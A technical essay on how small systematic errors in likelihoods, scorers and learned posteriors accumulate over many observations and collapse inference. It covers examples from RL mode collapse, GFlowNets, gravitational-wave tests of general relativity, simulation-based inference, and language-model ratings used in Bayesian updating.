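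GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe a temperature of 0.001 as common. At that temperature, if the reference model gives two outputs equal probability, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward output about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. In another of their examples, two outputs have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model makes the lower-reward one about seven times as likely. The lower-reward output remains more likely only at temperatures above about 0.13. At low temperatures, even perfect training would therefore produce a model that returns nearly the same output every time, because such a model maximizes the objective.

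*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a penalty of this kind prevents collapse, and proves that every option with a nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability. The proof is sound, but it still allows a probability of 10⁻⁴³, and in practice no sampler will ever produce an option that unlikely.

*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains language models toward the reference model times exp(βR), which is the same target with β in place of 1/T. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the reference model gives both the same probability, raising β from 1 to 15 raises the target odds for the correct answer from 2.7:1 to about 3.3 million:1.

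### The luckiest of many explanations

When a scorer compares two explanations, its persistent error favors the wrong one about half the time. With a million wrong explanations, some will almost certainly have large errors in their favor, and those rise to the top of the posterior.

Suppose M wrong explanations predict the data as well as the right one, A, and the scorer gives each a persistent error drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of τ nats per observation. Set the error on A to zero. The chance that a given error exceeds z standard deviations is roughly exp(−z²/2), so about M·exp(−z²/2) of the explanations exceed it. The largest error lies near the point where this number falls to one, which is z = √(2 ln M). Over n observations, the luckiest explanation therefore gains about

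$$n\,\tau\sqrt{2\ln M}$$

With a million explanations, an error of 0.01 nats per observation and 1,000 observations, this approximation gives about 53 nats, slightly above the exact average of 49. A typical explanation gains or loses about 10 nats.

The prior partly offsets this. If A has half the prior probability and the million rivals share the rest equally, each rival starts ln M, or about 14 nats, behind A. After 1,000 observations, the luckiest rival is still about 39 nats ahead. The next table repeats this calculation for other numbers of rivals.

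| Rival explanations | Gain of the luckiest (nats) | Cost of sharing the prior (nats) | Lead over A (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 5 | 26 |
| 10⁶ | 53 | 14 | 39 |
| 10²² | 101 | 51 | 50 |
| 10⁴⁰ | 136 | 92 | 44 |
| 10⁸⁰ | 192 | 184 | 8 |

The lead rises and then falls, because the penalty grows with ln M and the gain grows only with the square root of ln M. A prior that favors short explanations, such as the one in Bengio's proposal, produces this trade-off automatically. Singling out one explanation in a million takes about 20 bits, and a prior that halves with every bit lowers the explanation's log probability by 0.69 nats per bit, or about 14 nats in total.

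But this kind of prior covers explanations of every length at once, so the luckiest can come from whichever length suits it best. If A is very short, the largest lead is

$$\max_{L}\left(n\,\tau\sqrt{2L}-L\right)=\frac{(n\tau)^2}{2}$$

where L is the cost of a length in nats. With τ = 0.01, this is half a nat after 100 observations, 50 nats after 1,000 and 5,000 nats after 10,000. A preference for short explanations is therefore a good defense until n reaches about 1/τ and a poor one soon afterwards. It helps less if A is itself long, since A then pays as well. If A is as long as its rivals, the preference doesn't help at all.

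Rivals that actually predict worse than A must also overcome the true gap, D. By the same approximation, some rival catches up after about 2D/τ² observations. For a gap of 0.02 nats, the difference between coins with heads probabilities of 0.60 and 0.50, this takes about 400 observations. The first rival to catch up has an error of four standard deviations in its favor, which gains it 16 nats over those observations. The true gap offsets 8 nats and the prior offsets the other 8.

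Real explanations often share statements, so their errors aren't independent. This can make the explanations that the errors favor easier to find. Take the 10⁴⁰ explanations made of twenty statements with a hundred options each, and suppose each statement adds its own small error, while the total error still has a standard deviation of 0.01 nats per observation. A search can then pick the most overrated option for each statement separately. After 1,000 observations, the resulting explanation gains about 112 nats from these errors, more than the 92 it loses under an equal prior. Finding it takes only 2,000 evaluations of single options, so the size of the space does little to keep a search from reaching it. Jiralerspong and colleagues similarly model the error in a proxy reward as a sum of errors from the steps that build an object.

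All these figures assume raw scores, such as ratings that a developer treats as log-likelihoods. If the scorer's probabilities sum to one under every explanation, no rival can beat A in the long run by more than KL(p_A, q_A) per observation, which is how much the scorer's error about A lowers A's average log-likelihood. For a scorer that gives the 0.60 coin a heads probability of 0.62, this limit is 0.8 nats over 1,000 tosses, whether there are ten rivals or 10⁴⁰. With a probability of 0.72, it is 33 nats. A large hypothesis space makes it more likely that some rival gets close to the limit.

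Raising the likelihood to a power β makes the prior much less effective at limiting the luckiest explanation's lead, because βn replaces n in the formulas. After 100 observations, the prior limits that lead to half a nat at β = 1, but the lead can reach 50 nats at β = 10. Raising the whole weight, including the prior, to a power multiplies the lead but doesn't change which explanation ranks first.

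### How collapse appears in a sampler

A developer who runs a trained sampler sees the explanations it draws, but not their log odds. One way to measure the variety of these explanations is their effective number, 1/Σp², where p is each explanation's share of the draws. It equals 100 for a hundred equally common explanations and approaches 1 as one explanation's share approaches 1. The count should treat rewordings of the same explanation as one, because otherwise a repetitive sampler can look diverse.

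Suppose a hundred explanations deserve equal probability, but the scorer scores one of them 0.01 nats too high per observation. After 100 observations, the effective number of explanations is still 97. After 500 it is 2.8, and after 1,000 it is 1.01, with 99.6% of draws going to the favored explanation. With an exponent of 10, the posterior becomes this concentrated after only 100 observations. Each of the other 99 explanations then appears about once in 22,000 draws, so a user who asks for a few dozen draws will probably see none of them.

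The same symptom can come from a sampler that doesn't match its target. If a sampler trained on the flawed scorer for the cloudy water returned the old filter every time, more training or exploration should raise the cracked pipe's share of samples to the scorer's 47%. Raising it further to the correct 53% would require a better scorer.

Samplers can miss their target even when the rewards are exact. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) gives a simple case, a chain of states with high rewards at the two ends and low ones in between. The sampler starts at one end and either stops or moves on at each state. If it initially stops half the time at each state, it reaches the far end of a 30-step chain about once in a billion attempts, and it learns to stop early before it finds the other high reward. The choice of training loss can also cause collapse.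 In the molecule experiments of *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026), one setting of the loss made the sampler settle on a few high-value molecules.

A high exponent makes such failures worse. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, considers five possible outputs, three of them correct. At a very high β, a perfect sampler would give the correct outputs probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%, the same proportions as in the reference model. If the network can't represent this distribution, it could stay close to those proportions and be correct 93% of the time, or it could collapse, putting 88% of its probability on a single output, and be correct 98% of the time. Dymetman's figures imply that the collapsed version scores better on the training objective once β exceeds about 16.

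A low training loss doesn't rule out a missed group of explanations, because developers often measure the loss on the sampler's own draws. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) points out that a sampler can also match the target's mean reward while giving every object the wrong probability. A more direct test is to compare the difference in log-probability between two explanations with the difference in their log rewards, using many pairs and including some explanations from outside the sampler. If the two differences agree for every pair, the sampler matches its target. Any remaining collapse then comes from the scorer, the prior or the exponent, unless the evidence favors one explanation that strongly.

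Better exploration can make results worse when the target distribution is wrong. A strong sampler will find whichever of 10⁴⁰ explanations benefits most from the likelihood errors and return it almost every time, while a weak sampler may never come across it.

Collapse can also feed back into the scorer if developers train the scorer on the sampler's explanations. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, train a language model to sample chains of reasoning that connect a question to its answer. In one version, they also use the samples to update the model that scores the answers. On a task of classifying sentences as subjective or objective, this step raised accuracy from 71.4% to 75.2% with 10 training examples, lowered it from 81.1% to 78.7% with 20, and raised it from 87.7% to 89.9% with 50. They list as a limitation that the method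 assumes the base model is a "good" world model, and note that language models can be miscalibrated.

The danger is that the scorer trains more on whichever explanation already leads. Suppose a posterior based on 100 observations gives the old filter 53% and the cracked pipe 47%, and each round of retraining raises each explanation's score by 0.01 nats per observation times its share of the training samples. The filter's score rises slightly more in the first round, so the filter makes up more of the samples in the next. After ten rounds, its probability is about 99%, with no new observations of the water.

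## Measurements in physics and simulation-based inference

Most of the biased scorers so far were invented examples about coins and water samples. Scientists also combine approximate likelihoods over many real observations, and some have worked out how much the errors affect the combined result. Gravitational-wave astronomers have studied this especially closely because they analyze many events with the same approximate model.

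### Waveform errors and general relativity

General relativity predicts the shape of the gravitational waves that two black holes send out when they merge. Physicists test the theory by adding a deviation parameter, α, to the predicted waveform. If general relativity is right, α is zero. A single merger, or event, usually gives only a rough estimate of α, so physicists combine the events in a catalogue.

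The predicted waveforms are approximations that leave out some physical effects and rely on numerical simulations of limited accuracy. An error that resembles a deviation from general relativity moves the estimate of α away from zero even if the theory is correct.

Moore, Finch and colleagues (2021), in *Testing general relativity with gravitational-wave catalogs*, calculated how such errors add up. They assumed that general relativity is correct, so any evidence against it beyond chance had to come from the waveforms. They also treated the waveform as a linear function of its parameters near their true values, which makes each event's likelihood for α a bell curve. With α suitably scaled, and ignoring the random effect of detector noise, the curve has

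$$\text{standard deviation}=\frac{1}{\rho},\qquad \text{shift away from zero}=\pm\sqrt{2M}$$

Here ρ is the signal-to-noise ratio, the event's loudness relative to the detector's noise, and M is the mismatch, which measures how much the model waveform differs in shape from the true one. A louder event narrows the curve but doesn't reduce the shift. At ρ = 20 and M = 0.001, the standard deviation is 0.050 and the shift is 0.045, so the error is hard to notice in one event.

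This is a worst case because it assumes that the whole waveform error looks like a deviation, and that changes in the black holes' masses or spins can't absorb any of it.

Some deviations would be the same in every event, such as one caused by a nonzero mass of the graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity. Physicists then multiply the events' likelihoods for α. The evidence for a deviation is the Bayes factor, the probability of the data when α is free divided by their probability when α is zero. For N equally loud events, its logarithm is approximately

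$$\log B\approx\begin{cases}NM\rho^2 & \text{if every error shifts }\alpha\text{ the same way}\\ M\rho^2 & \text{if the directions are random (on average)}\end{cases}\;-\;\log\frac{\rho\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

The last term penalizes the theory with a free α for spreading its predictions over a range of values. In the example above, each event contributes 0.4 nats of bias. One event still favors general relativity by about 5 to 1, because the penalty is larger than the bias. If the errors all point the same way, 35 events favor a deviation by more than 22,000 to 1, the threshold that Moore and colleagues use for a false claim. If the errors point in random directions, 100 events favor general relativity by about 50 to 1.

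General relativity is especially vulnerable to bias in this comparison because it is a special case of the alternative model. With α free, the alternative can come as close to general relativity as the data require, so the evidence for general relativity grows only with the logarithm of N. A bias that grows with N eventually exceeds that evidence, however small the bias is per event.

Moore and colleagues expect real errors to fall between the two extremes. The errors are unlikely to resemble the same deviation in every event, but they aren't independent either, since all the events are analyzed with the same waveform model. Partial cancellation mainly delays the problem. If three-quarters of the errors shift α upward and the rest shift it downward, their formula gives a quarter of the growth rate, and the false claim takes about 140 events instead of 35.

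### Multiplying likelihoods or Bayes factors

Other deviations could differ from one event to the next. Physicists then give each event its own α, calculate a separate Bayes factor for it, and multiply the Bayes factors. The evidence for a deviation becomes

$$\log B\approx N\left[M\rho^2-\log\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\right]$$

Each event now has its own penalty, so the total penalty also grows in proportion to N. In the earlier notation, Mρ² is the differential bias b, and the penalty is roughly the true gap D. The direction of the errors no longer matters, because each event's α can follow its error in either direction.

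With a mismatch of 0.001, the bias and the penalty are equal at a signal-to-noise ratio of 55.68. At a ratio of 20, each event adds 1.7 nats in favor of general relativity, so a larger catalogue strengthens the correct conclusion. At a ratio of 60, each event adds 0.4 nats against general relativity, and about 24 events are enough for a false claim.

Moore and colleagues then simulated more realistic catalogues. The signal-to-noise ratios ranged from 20 to 200, with quiet events much more common than loud ones, and the mismatches ranged from 0.0001 to 0.01. Small mismatches were far more common than large ones in the good case, while the distribution was more even in the bad case. Together with the other choices, these two cases gave eight scenarios, and the evidence for a false deviation grew rapidly in four.

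| Method | Direction of the errors | Good waveforms | Bad waveforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply likelihoods | Random | Little growth | Little growth |
| Multiply likelihoods | Always the same | Rapid growth | Rapid growth |
| Multiply Bayes factors | Random | Decline | Rapid growth |
| Multiply Bayes factors | Always the same | Decline | Rapid growth |

In the worst scenarios, a false deviation appears after about 10 events when physicists multiply likelihoods and about 30 when they multiply Bayes factors. This can happen even when the waveform model is accurate enough to analyze each event on its own.

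Hu and Veitch (2022), in *Accumulating errors in tests of general relativity with gravitational waves*, dropped part of the worst-case assumption by letting parameters such as the masses absorb some of the waveform error. They point out that ignoring this effect, as the earlier study did, may overstate the evidence for a deviation from general relativity. They simulated catalogues for two planned detectors, the Einstein Telescope and Cosmic Explorer, which together should find around 100,000 mergers a year.

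With roughly today's waveform accuracy, the error shifted the estimate by more than one standard deviation in 18% of events. When Hu and Veitch multiplied the likelihoods, the combined shift typically passed one standard deviation after about 1,000 events. With mismatches about a thousand times smaller, this took 100,000 to a million events. Both results are far milder than the worst case, where the combined estimate is more than five standard deviations off after 35 events. The comparison is inexact because Hu and Veitch included events with a signal-to-noise ratio as low as 8.

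Multiplying Bayes factors gave the right answer for the full catalogues because only 7% of events favored a deviation and the rest outweighed them. But some physicists prefer to test the theory on "golden" events, which are loud and have clean data. When Hu and Veitch kept only events above a chosen loudness and without detected overlapping signals, the Bayes factors also favored a false deviation. Selecting the best data reduced the random noise but not the waveform error, so bias made up more of the remaining error.

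They also found that waveform errors can enter the same analysis twice. If two signals overlap, physicists subtract one before analyzing the other, using the same inaccurate waveform model for both steps.

### What real catalogues show

In *GWTC-4.0* (2026), a set of three papers, the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations tested general relativity on 91 events. By July 2026, *GWTC-5.0* (2026) had raised the number to 168. The collaborations found no evidence for physics beyond general relativity in either catalogue. Many of these events are quieter than those in the worst-case calculation, so the catalogues don't directly test that calculation.

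The second *GWTC-4.0* paper reports that the 90% interval includes zero deviation for more than 90% of events. This is good evidence that the model suits single events, but it would hardly reveal a small bias shared by all of them. Suppose a waveform error shifted every estimate by 0.3 standard deviations in the same direction. About 88% of the intervals would still contain zero, and 91 events are too few to distinguish that from 90%. But the combined estimate would be off by nearly three of its own standard deviations.

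A newly merged black hole briefly vibrates, and general relativity predicts the frequency of this "ringdown" and how quickly it fades. In the third *GWTC-4.0* paper, the combined result for the fading time looked suspicious, reaching 99.3% on a scale where lower values mean better agreement with general relativity. The collaborations estimated an uncertainty range of 94.8% to 100% by redrawing the events at random. They also generated catalogues of 17 events with one waveform model and analyzed them with another. They list waveform errors and chance variation in a small catalogue among the possible causes of the high value.

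In *GWTC-5.0*, general relativity's prediction still lies in the tails of the combined ringdown results. The estimated fading time is 9% longer than predicted, with an interval from 1% shorter to 22% longer. The agreement has improved since the previous catalogue. This would be expected if the discrepancy came from chance, whereas a shared bias should become more obvious as events are added. But the improvement came largely from one very loud event, so it is weak evidence either way.

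Bias has also forced the collaborations to drop a test of whether the early and late parts of a signal imply the same final black hole. Other researchers had shown that the test can indicate false deviations even for ordinary mergers.

The method for combining events also changes the strength of the evidence in real data. Chandra and Calderón Bustillo (2026), in *Testing General Relativity with GWTC-4.0 through mixture models*, reanalyzed the published results using three assumptions. For one of ten deviation parameters in an analysis of the early signal, the Bayes factors in favor of general relativity were:

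| Assumption about the deviation | Bayes factor for general relativity |
|---|---|
| The same in every event | About 900 |
| Varies between events along a bell curve | About 20,000 |
| Present in only some events, with no assumed pattern | 18 |

Chandra and Calderón Bustillo recommend the last assumption as the most flexible, and they take the smaller Bayes factor as a sign that the standard methods are too restrictive. But part of the difference comes from their method, which treats every possible share of events that obey general relativity as equally likely in advance. Their formula therefore limits the Bayes factor in favor of all N events obeying it to at most N + 1, however clear the data are. So a Bayes factor of 18 doesn't show that the larger ones are wrong.

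Their method doesn't stop small shared errors from adding up either. They present as a strength its potential to reveal a real violation in a catalogue of 50 events when only about five favor a deviation, each by just 2 to 1. Waveform errors that favored a deviation equally strongly in five events would look the same as a real violation.

### What a network can learn from a simulator

Gravitational-wave physicists can write down an approximate likelihood, but in many other sciences researchers have only a simulator, a program that takes the parameters of a theory and generates synthetic data. Amerio (2026), in *GenSBI*, gives the example of simulating how matter spreads through the universe. Researchers can run the program, but to calculate the probability of one map of galaxies, they would have to add up the contributions of every possible starting arrangement of matter.

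In simulation-based inference, researchers run the simulator many times with parameters drawn from the prior and train a neural network on the results. The network can learn several quantities, and most of them must be computed for each observation and multiplied together when there are n independent observations.

| What the network learns | How to combine n observations | How often its errors enter |
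|---|---|---|
| The likelihood of one observation | Multiply the likelihoods and the prior | n times |
| The likelihood divided by the observation's overall probability | Multiply the ratios and the prior | n times |
| The posterior given one observation | Multiply the posteriors, then divide by the prior n − 1 times | n times |
| The posterior given all n observations together | Nothing to combine | Once |

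Amerio says an advantage of a learned likelihood is that it extends easily to many independent observations. However, extending it this way also lets its errors accumulate.

Each single-observation posterior in the third row contains a copy of the prior, and dividing out the extra copies makes errors relatively larger. These posteriors may therefore look safer than they are because they are already normalized and include the prior. Suppose the prior for a parameter is a bell curve with a precision (one divided by the variance) of 1, and each observation adds 0.1. A single-observation posterior should have a precision of 1.1, and the combined posterior should have 1 + 0.1n. If the network's posteriors are 5% too precise, at 1.155, the combined precision is 1 + 0.155n, so a 5% error in each posterior inflates the evidence by 55%.

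Errors in the other direction can be worse. If each of the network's posteriors has a precision of 0.99, which is 10% too low, the combined precision after n observations is 1 − 0.01n. This reaches zero at 100 observations, and beyond that the result is no longer a probability distribution.

Training on whole datasets, as in the last row, avoids the multiplication. However, *Theoretical guidelines for annealed Langevin dynamics in compositional simulation-based inference* (2026) notes that the number of simulations grows with n and that the network needs retraining for each new n.

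### Overconfidence before any multiplication

Learned posteriors can be overconfident even for a single observation. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, ran the coverage check described earlier on a range of methods, and every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Training on a large number of simulations didn't guarantee that a method would avoid overconfidence. Averaging several networks consistently raised coverage.

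In *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, Delaunoy (2024) argues that overconfidence is the more harmful error in science because it can make researchers reject a correct theory, while too much uncertainty can only stop them from rejecting one. Delaunoy describes two ways to reduce overconfidence: a training method called balancing, and Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about their own weights.

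By 2026, results on standard benchmarks looked much better. Amerio reports well-calibrated posteriors in every configuration. A classifier trained to tell the networks' samples from correct ones averaged 50% to 56% accuracy, depending on the problem, compared with 50% for guessing.

A shift of about 0.3 standard deviations, as in the gravitational-wave example, would be enough for a classifier to reach 56% accuracy. The benchmark score doesn't show whether such shifts share a direction and would therefore add up when researchers combine the posteriors.

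Benchmarks also usually assume that the simulator is correct. O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, still describe overconfidence as a concern for real applications, and note that accuracy can fall sharply when the simulator misrepresents the real process. In such cases, real data can resemble the simulated data closely enough to pass a check for unfamiliar inputs, even though the inferred parameters are wrong.

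### Adding scores

A popular way to combine many observations uses diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. At each step, it needs the score, which is the gradient of the log probability density and points toward more probable values. (This statistical score has nothing to do with the scorer in earlier sections.) Because logarithms turn products into sums, researchers can train a network on single observations and add its scores:

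$$\nabla\log p(\theta\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla\log p(\theta\mid x_j)-(n-1)\,\nabla\log p(\theta)$$

This is exact when the observations are independent given the parameters θ and there is no noise. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) lists this independence and numerical stability as conditions for accurate results. During sampling there is noise, and the score of the noisy combined posterior is generally not this sum.

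*Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a tutorial review, describes the plain version of the method, which starts from noise with variance 1/n, as unstable and prone to error accumulation. The review credits Arruda and colleagues, who developed the method for large hierarchical models in 2025, with starting from ordinary noise and letting the solver adapt its step size. Both changes reduce the errors. Another option is to train on small groups of observations, which leaves fewer scores to add but requires more simulations.

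Some of the trouble comes from the sampler, not the network. In *Scalable Diffusion SBI for Compositional Inference under Simulator Misspecification* (2026), numerical problems appeared in a simple Gaussian example even when every score was exact.

### When the error levels off

One might expect the error in a combined score to grow with every observation. Touron, Cardoso and colleagues (2025), in *Error analysis of a compositional score-based algorithm for simulation-based inference*, found a case where it doesn't. They studied an algorithm called GAUSS, which treats the prior and each single-observation posterior as bell curves and combines their scores as a weighted sum:

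$$s=\Lambda^{-1}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n}P_j\,s_j-(n-1)\,P_0\,s_0\Big),\qquad \Lambda=\sum_{j=1}^{n}P_j-(n-1)\,P_0$$

Here s_j is the learned score for observation j at the current noise level. The precision matrix P_j, the inverse of a covariance matrix, describes how precisely observation j and the current noisy value together determine the parameters. The prior has score s₀ and precision matrix P₀. Dividing by the normalizing matrix Λ makes the sum behave more like an average.

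Touron and colleagues assume that the root-mean-square error of each single-observation score is at most ε_s and the error in each precision matrix is at most ε_P. They prove that the mean squared error of the combined score is at most

$$\Big[\|\Lambda^{-1}\|\Big(nK\varepsilon_s+n(g+\varepsilon_s)\big(\varepsilon_P+r(K+\varepsilon_P)\big)+(n-1)\,g_0K_0\,r\Big)\Big]^2,\qquad r=\frac{n\,\varepsilon_P\|\Lambda^{-1}\|}{1-n\,\varepsilon_P\|\Lambda^{-1}\|}$$

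K bounds the size of the precision matrices of the single-observation posteriors, and g bounds the typical size of their scores. K₀ and g₀ do the same for the prior. The bound holds only when nε_P‖Λ⁻¹‖ is below 1.

They tested it on a two-dimensional Gaussian problem with up to 50 observations, where they could calculate every true score. To their surprise, the measured error and the bound both leveled off as the number of observations n increased. The bound has a factor of n because it adds n errors, but the inverse of the normalizing matrix shrinks roughly as 1/n, which largely cancels that factor.

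The condition on ε_P resembles the condition that the bias b be smaller than the true gap D. Since Λ⁻¹ shrinks roughly as 1/n, each precision error must be smaller than the precision that an observation adds. The earlier example, where the network gave a precision of 0.99 instead of 1.1, fails this test because its error of 0.11 exceeds the 0.1 that each observation adds. At the noisiest step, the condition fails at exactly 100 observations.

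How soon the error levels off also depends on the noise. If a single parameter has a prior variance of 1, each observation measures it with a variance of 1, and the precision matrices are exact, the bound on the root-mean-square error reduces to n‖Λ⁻¹‖Kε_s. The table gives this bound as a multiple of the single-observation error.

| Observations | Noise variance 0.5 | Noise variance 0.01 | Noise variance 0.0001 |
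|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 50 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 92 | 909 |

In the early, noisy steps, the combined error is at most about three times a single error. In the last steps, where little noise remains, the normalizing matrix has almost no effect, and the bound grows nearly in proportion to n. This agrees with the experiment, in which the error leveled off sooner at some stages of sampling than at others.

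Even if the combined error stops growing, the posterior can still be inaccurate because it narrows as observations are added. Suppose the prior is flat, each observation measures a parameter with a standard deviation of 1, and every learned score has the same error of 0.1. Without noise, the errors over n observations add up to 0.1n, but the log posterior also becomes n times as sharply curved, so its peak is always off by 0.1. After 100 observations, the posterior's standard deviation is 0.1, so the peak is one standard deviation from the true value. After 10,000, it is ten standard deviations away, and the log posterior is 50 nats higher at the peak than at the true value.

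Errors with random signs would do much less harm, because the shift would then shrink as fast as the posterior narrows.

Touron and colleagues want to use their bound to guarantee that the samples are close to the correct posterior in Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the samples would have to move to match it. The example above has a Wasserstein error of about 0.1 after both 100 and 10,000 observations. The guarantee would be valuable to an engineer who needs to know the parameter to within 0.2, but a physicist asking whether the parameter is exactly zero could still become certain of the wrong answer.

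The theorem also doesn't cover errors from approximating posteriors as Gaussian, which are absent in the Gaussian test problem but present in most applications. It assumes that each single-observation score is accurate, on average, across the combined posterior, which Touron and colleagues acknowledge is questionable. As observations accumulate, the combined posterior shrinks, and for some observations it may lie in the tails of their own posteriors, where the network had few training examples.

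## Measurements with language models as scorers

Developers often ask a language model to rate how well each explanation in ordinary language fits the evidence. Some researchers have put these ratings into Bayes' rule, and others have measured how a model's stated probabilities change as it reads more.

### Ratings in place of likelihoods

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent that forecasts yes-or-no events by searching the web. One example question is whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. After each search, a language model rewrites a short summary of the evidence and states a new probability, without using explicit likelihoods. For 80 questions, Murphy fed the same search results into an explicit Bayesian update and compared the two methods.

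The update needs a likelihood for each search result. Murphy had Gemini 3 Flash rate how typical the result looked on a scale from 0 to 10, once assuming that the answer is yes and once assuming that it is no. If r is the rating and P₀ the prior probability of yes, the final log odds are

$$\log\frac{P_0}{1-P_0}+\beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{r_t(\text{yes})+0.5}{r_t(\text{no})+0.5}$$

The prior is a prediction market's price, or 50% where there is no market. Adding 0.5 prevents a rating of zero from ruling out an answer. The exponent β (Murphy writes α) applies only to the likelihood.

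Suppose nine searches each score 7 under yes and 5 under no. Each search adds 0.31 nats, so together they raise the probability of yes from 50% to 94%. With β = 0.35 the probability rises to 73%, and with β = 0.05 it rises to 53%.

Murphy tried a range of exponents for each way of eliciting the ratings and reported the best one. Forecasts are scored on the Brier Index, which is 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for someone who always answers 50%.

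| What the model saw when rating a search result | Best exponent | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prior alone) | | 63.1 |
| The result | 0.05 | 63.1 |
| The result, the query and all earlier results | 0 | 63.1 |
| The result, the query and the agent's evidence summary | 0.35 | 64.9 |
| A shortened result, the query, the evidence summary and earlier shortened results | 0.35 | 65.7 |
| Running judgment, no explicit likelihoods | | 70.4 |

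The best explicit update improved on the prior by a bit more than a third as much as the running judgment did. Murphy also asked for the log ratio directly in a single call. The answers were inflated, often had the wrong sign, and led to worse forecasts than the ratings did.

Murphy selected the exponents on the same 80 questions used for scoring. This gave the explicit updates an advantage, but they still performed worse. The ranking among them is less certain. Removing the evidence summary from the best version raised the mean squared error by 0.006, with an interval from −0.012 to 0.029.

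The exponent is there because search results overlap, so adding their ratings counts some evidence more than once. But overlap alone is unlikely to explain the lowest exponents. The agent can make at most nine searches before submitting a forecast, and even if all nine returned the same article, the right correction would be to divide the total by nine, an exponent of 0.11. Rating each result in light of all the earlier ones should also prevent double counting if the ratings are accurate, yet that version did best with an exponent of zero, which ignores the ratings. If the summed ratings had usually favored the right answer, a small positive exponent should have helped.

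So the ratings themselves were probably poor. But 80 questions are too few to determine the exponents precisely, and Murphy's experiment doesn't separate overlap from errors in the scorer.

Error may come from the offset that arises when scores don't sum to one. Murphy calls the ratings "likelihood surrogates", not normalized likelihoods. Suppose news stories about a proposed event tend to sound more typical of a world where it happens, so uninformative results average 6 under yes and 5 under no. Each search then adds about 0.17 nats for yes, and nine searches turn even odds into 4.5 to 1.

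The running judgment has an advantage over a sum of ratings because the model can reinterpret what it read earlier. In one run on the WorldAtlas question, the forecast rose from 5% to 65% when the agent found that the president had signed an order renaming the gulf. It stayed there through seven inconclusive steps, then fell to 28% at submission without a new search, because the model's final reasoning gave weight to earlier signs that the site used static map images. An explicit update would have added a term for every inconclusive search, and any small bias in those terms would have stayed in the total.

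Reinterpretation is also unreliable. The other four runs missed the point about static maps, and the average forecast was 57% for an event that didn't happen.

### The case for explicit updating

Papamarkou and colleagues support the idea that Murphy tested. Their position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning argues that the orchestration of AI agents should be "Bayes-consistent". As Murphy describes their suggestion, a language model would estimate the likelihoods, and the system would temper them with an exponent and use Bayes' rule to update its numerical beliefs. Murphy concedes that the running judgment may not satisfy the consistency conditions of Bayesian inference.

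In *Split the Labor*, Wu (2026) argues on practical grounds for keeping the arithmetic explicit, because reading a source and combining many readings are different jobs, and combining them calls for fixed rules that people can inspect. Many systems use a fixed rule, but they only add up the sources that support a claim and compare the total with a threshold. This ignores the sources that could have supported the claim but didn't.

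In Wu's example, a reader finds support for a claim in 90% of sources if the claim is true and in 20% if it is false, and the claim's prior probability is 20%. Each source with support adds 1.50 nats to the claim's log odds, and each source without it subtracts 2.08. Counting supporting sources gives the same score whether two of three or two of six support the claim, but the claim's probability is 39% in the first case and about 0.1% in the second.

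The explicit method depends heavily on the assumed rates. In the same example, suppose the reader actually finds support in only 70% of sources when the claim is true. With two supporting sources out of six, the correct probability is then 5.7%, nearly fifty times the calculated one. If the real rate is below 58%, the calculated log odds of a true claim fall on average with every source added. This happens even though the reader still finds support far more often for true claims than for false ones, because the bias in the assumed rates exceeds the true gap.

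Wu proposes estimating these rates from past cases with known outcomes instead of using the model's stated confidence, which tends to be poorly calibrated. This should work better than untested ratings when past cases resemble new ones. But the system Wu measured still uses weighted votes, so only a mathematical argument supports the proposed log-ratio method.

Murphy's negative result is therefore evidence against one way of getting likelihoods from a language model. Bayes' rule would have combined accurate likelihoods correctly, but a designer choosing between the two methods today has to use the likelihoods a model can supply, and those were not accurate enough on these 80 questions.

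### Checking predictions against labels

Explicit reweighting has worked better when the language model doesn't estimate probabilities. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) maintains a population of hypotheses written in plain language, such as "the label is 1 if the sum of the digits is even". One language model proposes and revises the hypotheses. A model also applies each hypothesis to labeled examples, and a program counts the mistakes.

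For classification, the likelihood assumes that every hypothesis errs on a fixed 5% of examples. A correct prediction multiplies a hypothesis's weight by 0.95 and a wrong one by 0.05, so each additional mistake makes a hypothesis 19 times less likely. In logarithms, the difference between hypotheses A and B is

$$\log\frac{p(\text{labels}\mid A)}{p(\text{labels}\mid B)}=(m_B-m_A)\,\log\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx 2.94\,(m_B-m_A)$$

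where m is the number of mistakes. Zhang and colleagues calculate weights on the most recent 40 examples. A hypothesis with two mistakes is then favored by about 130,000 to 1 over a hypothesis with six, even though both are right most of the time. With weights like these, one hypothesis takes over the population early, and the search loses the alternatives it could have improved.

To prevent this, they divide the log-likelihoods by a number that falls steadily from 10 to 1 during training, which is the same as raising the likelihoods to a power that grows from 0.1 to 1. The odds between those two hypotheses start at only 3.2 to 1 and return to 130,000 to 1 by the end. The annealing therefore protects the search but leaves the final posterior as concentrated as before.

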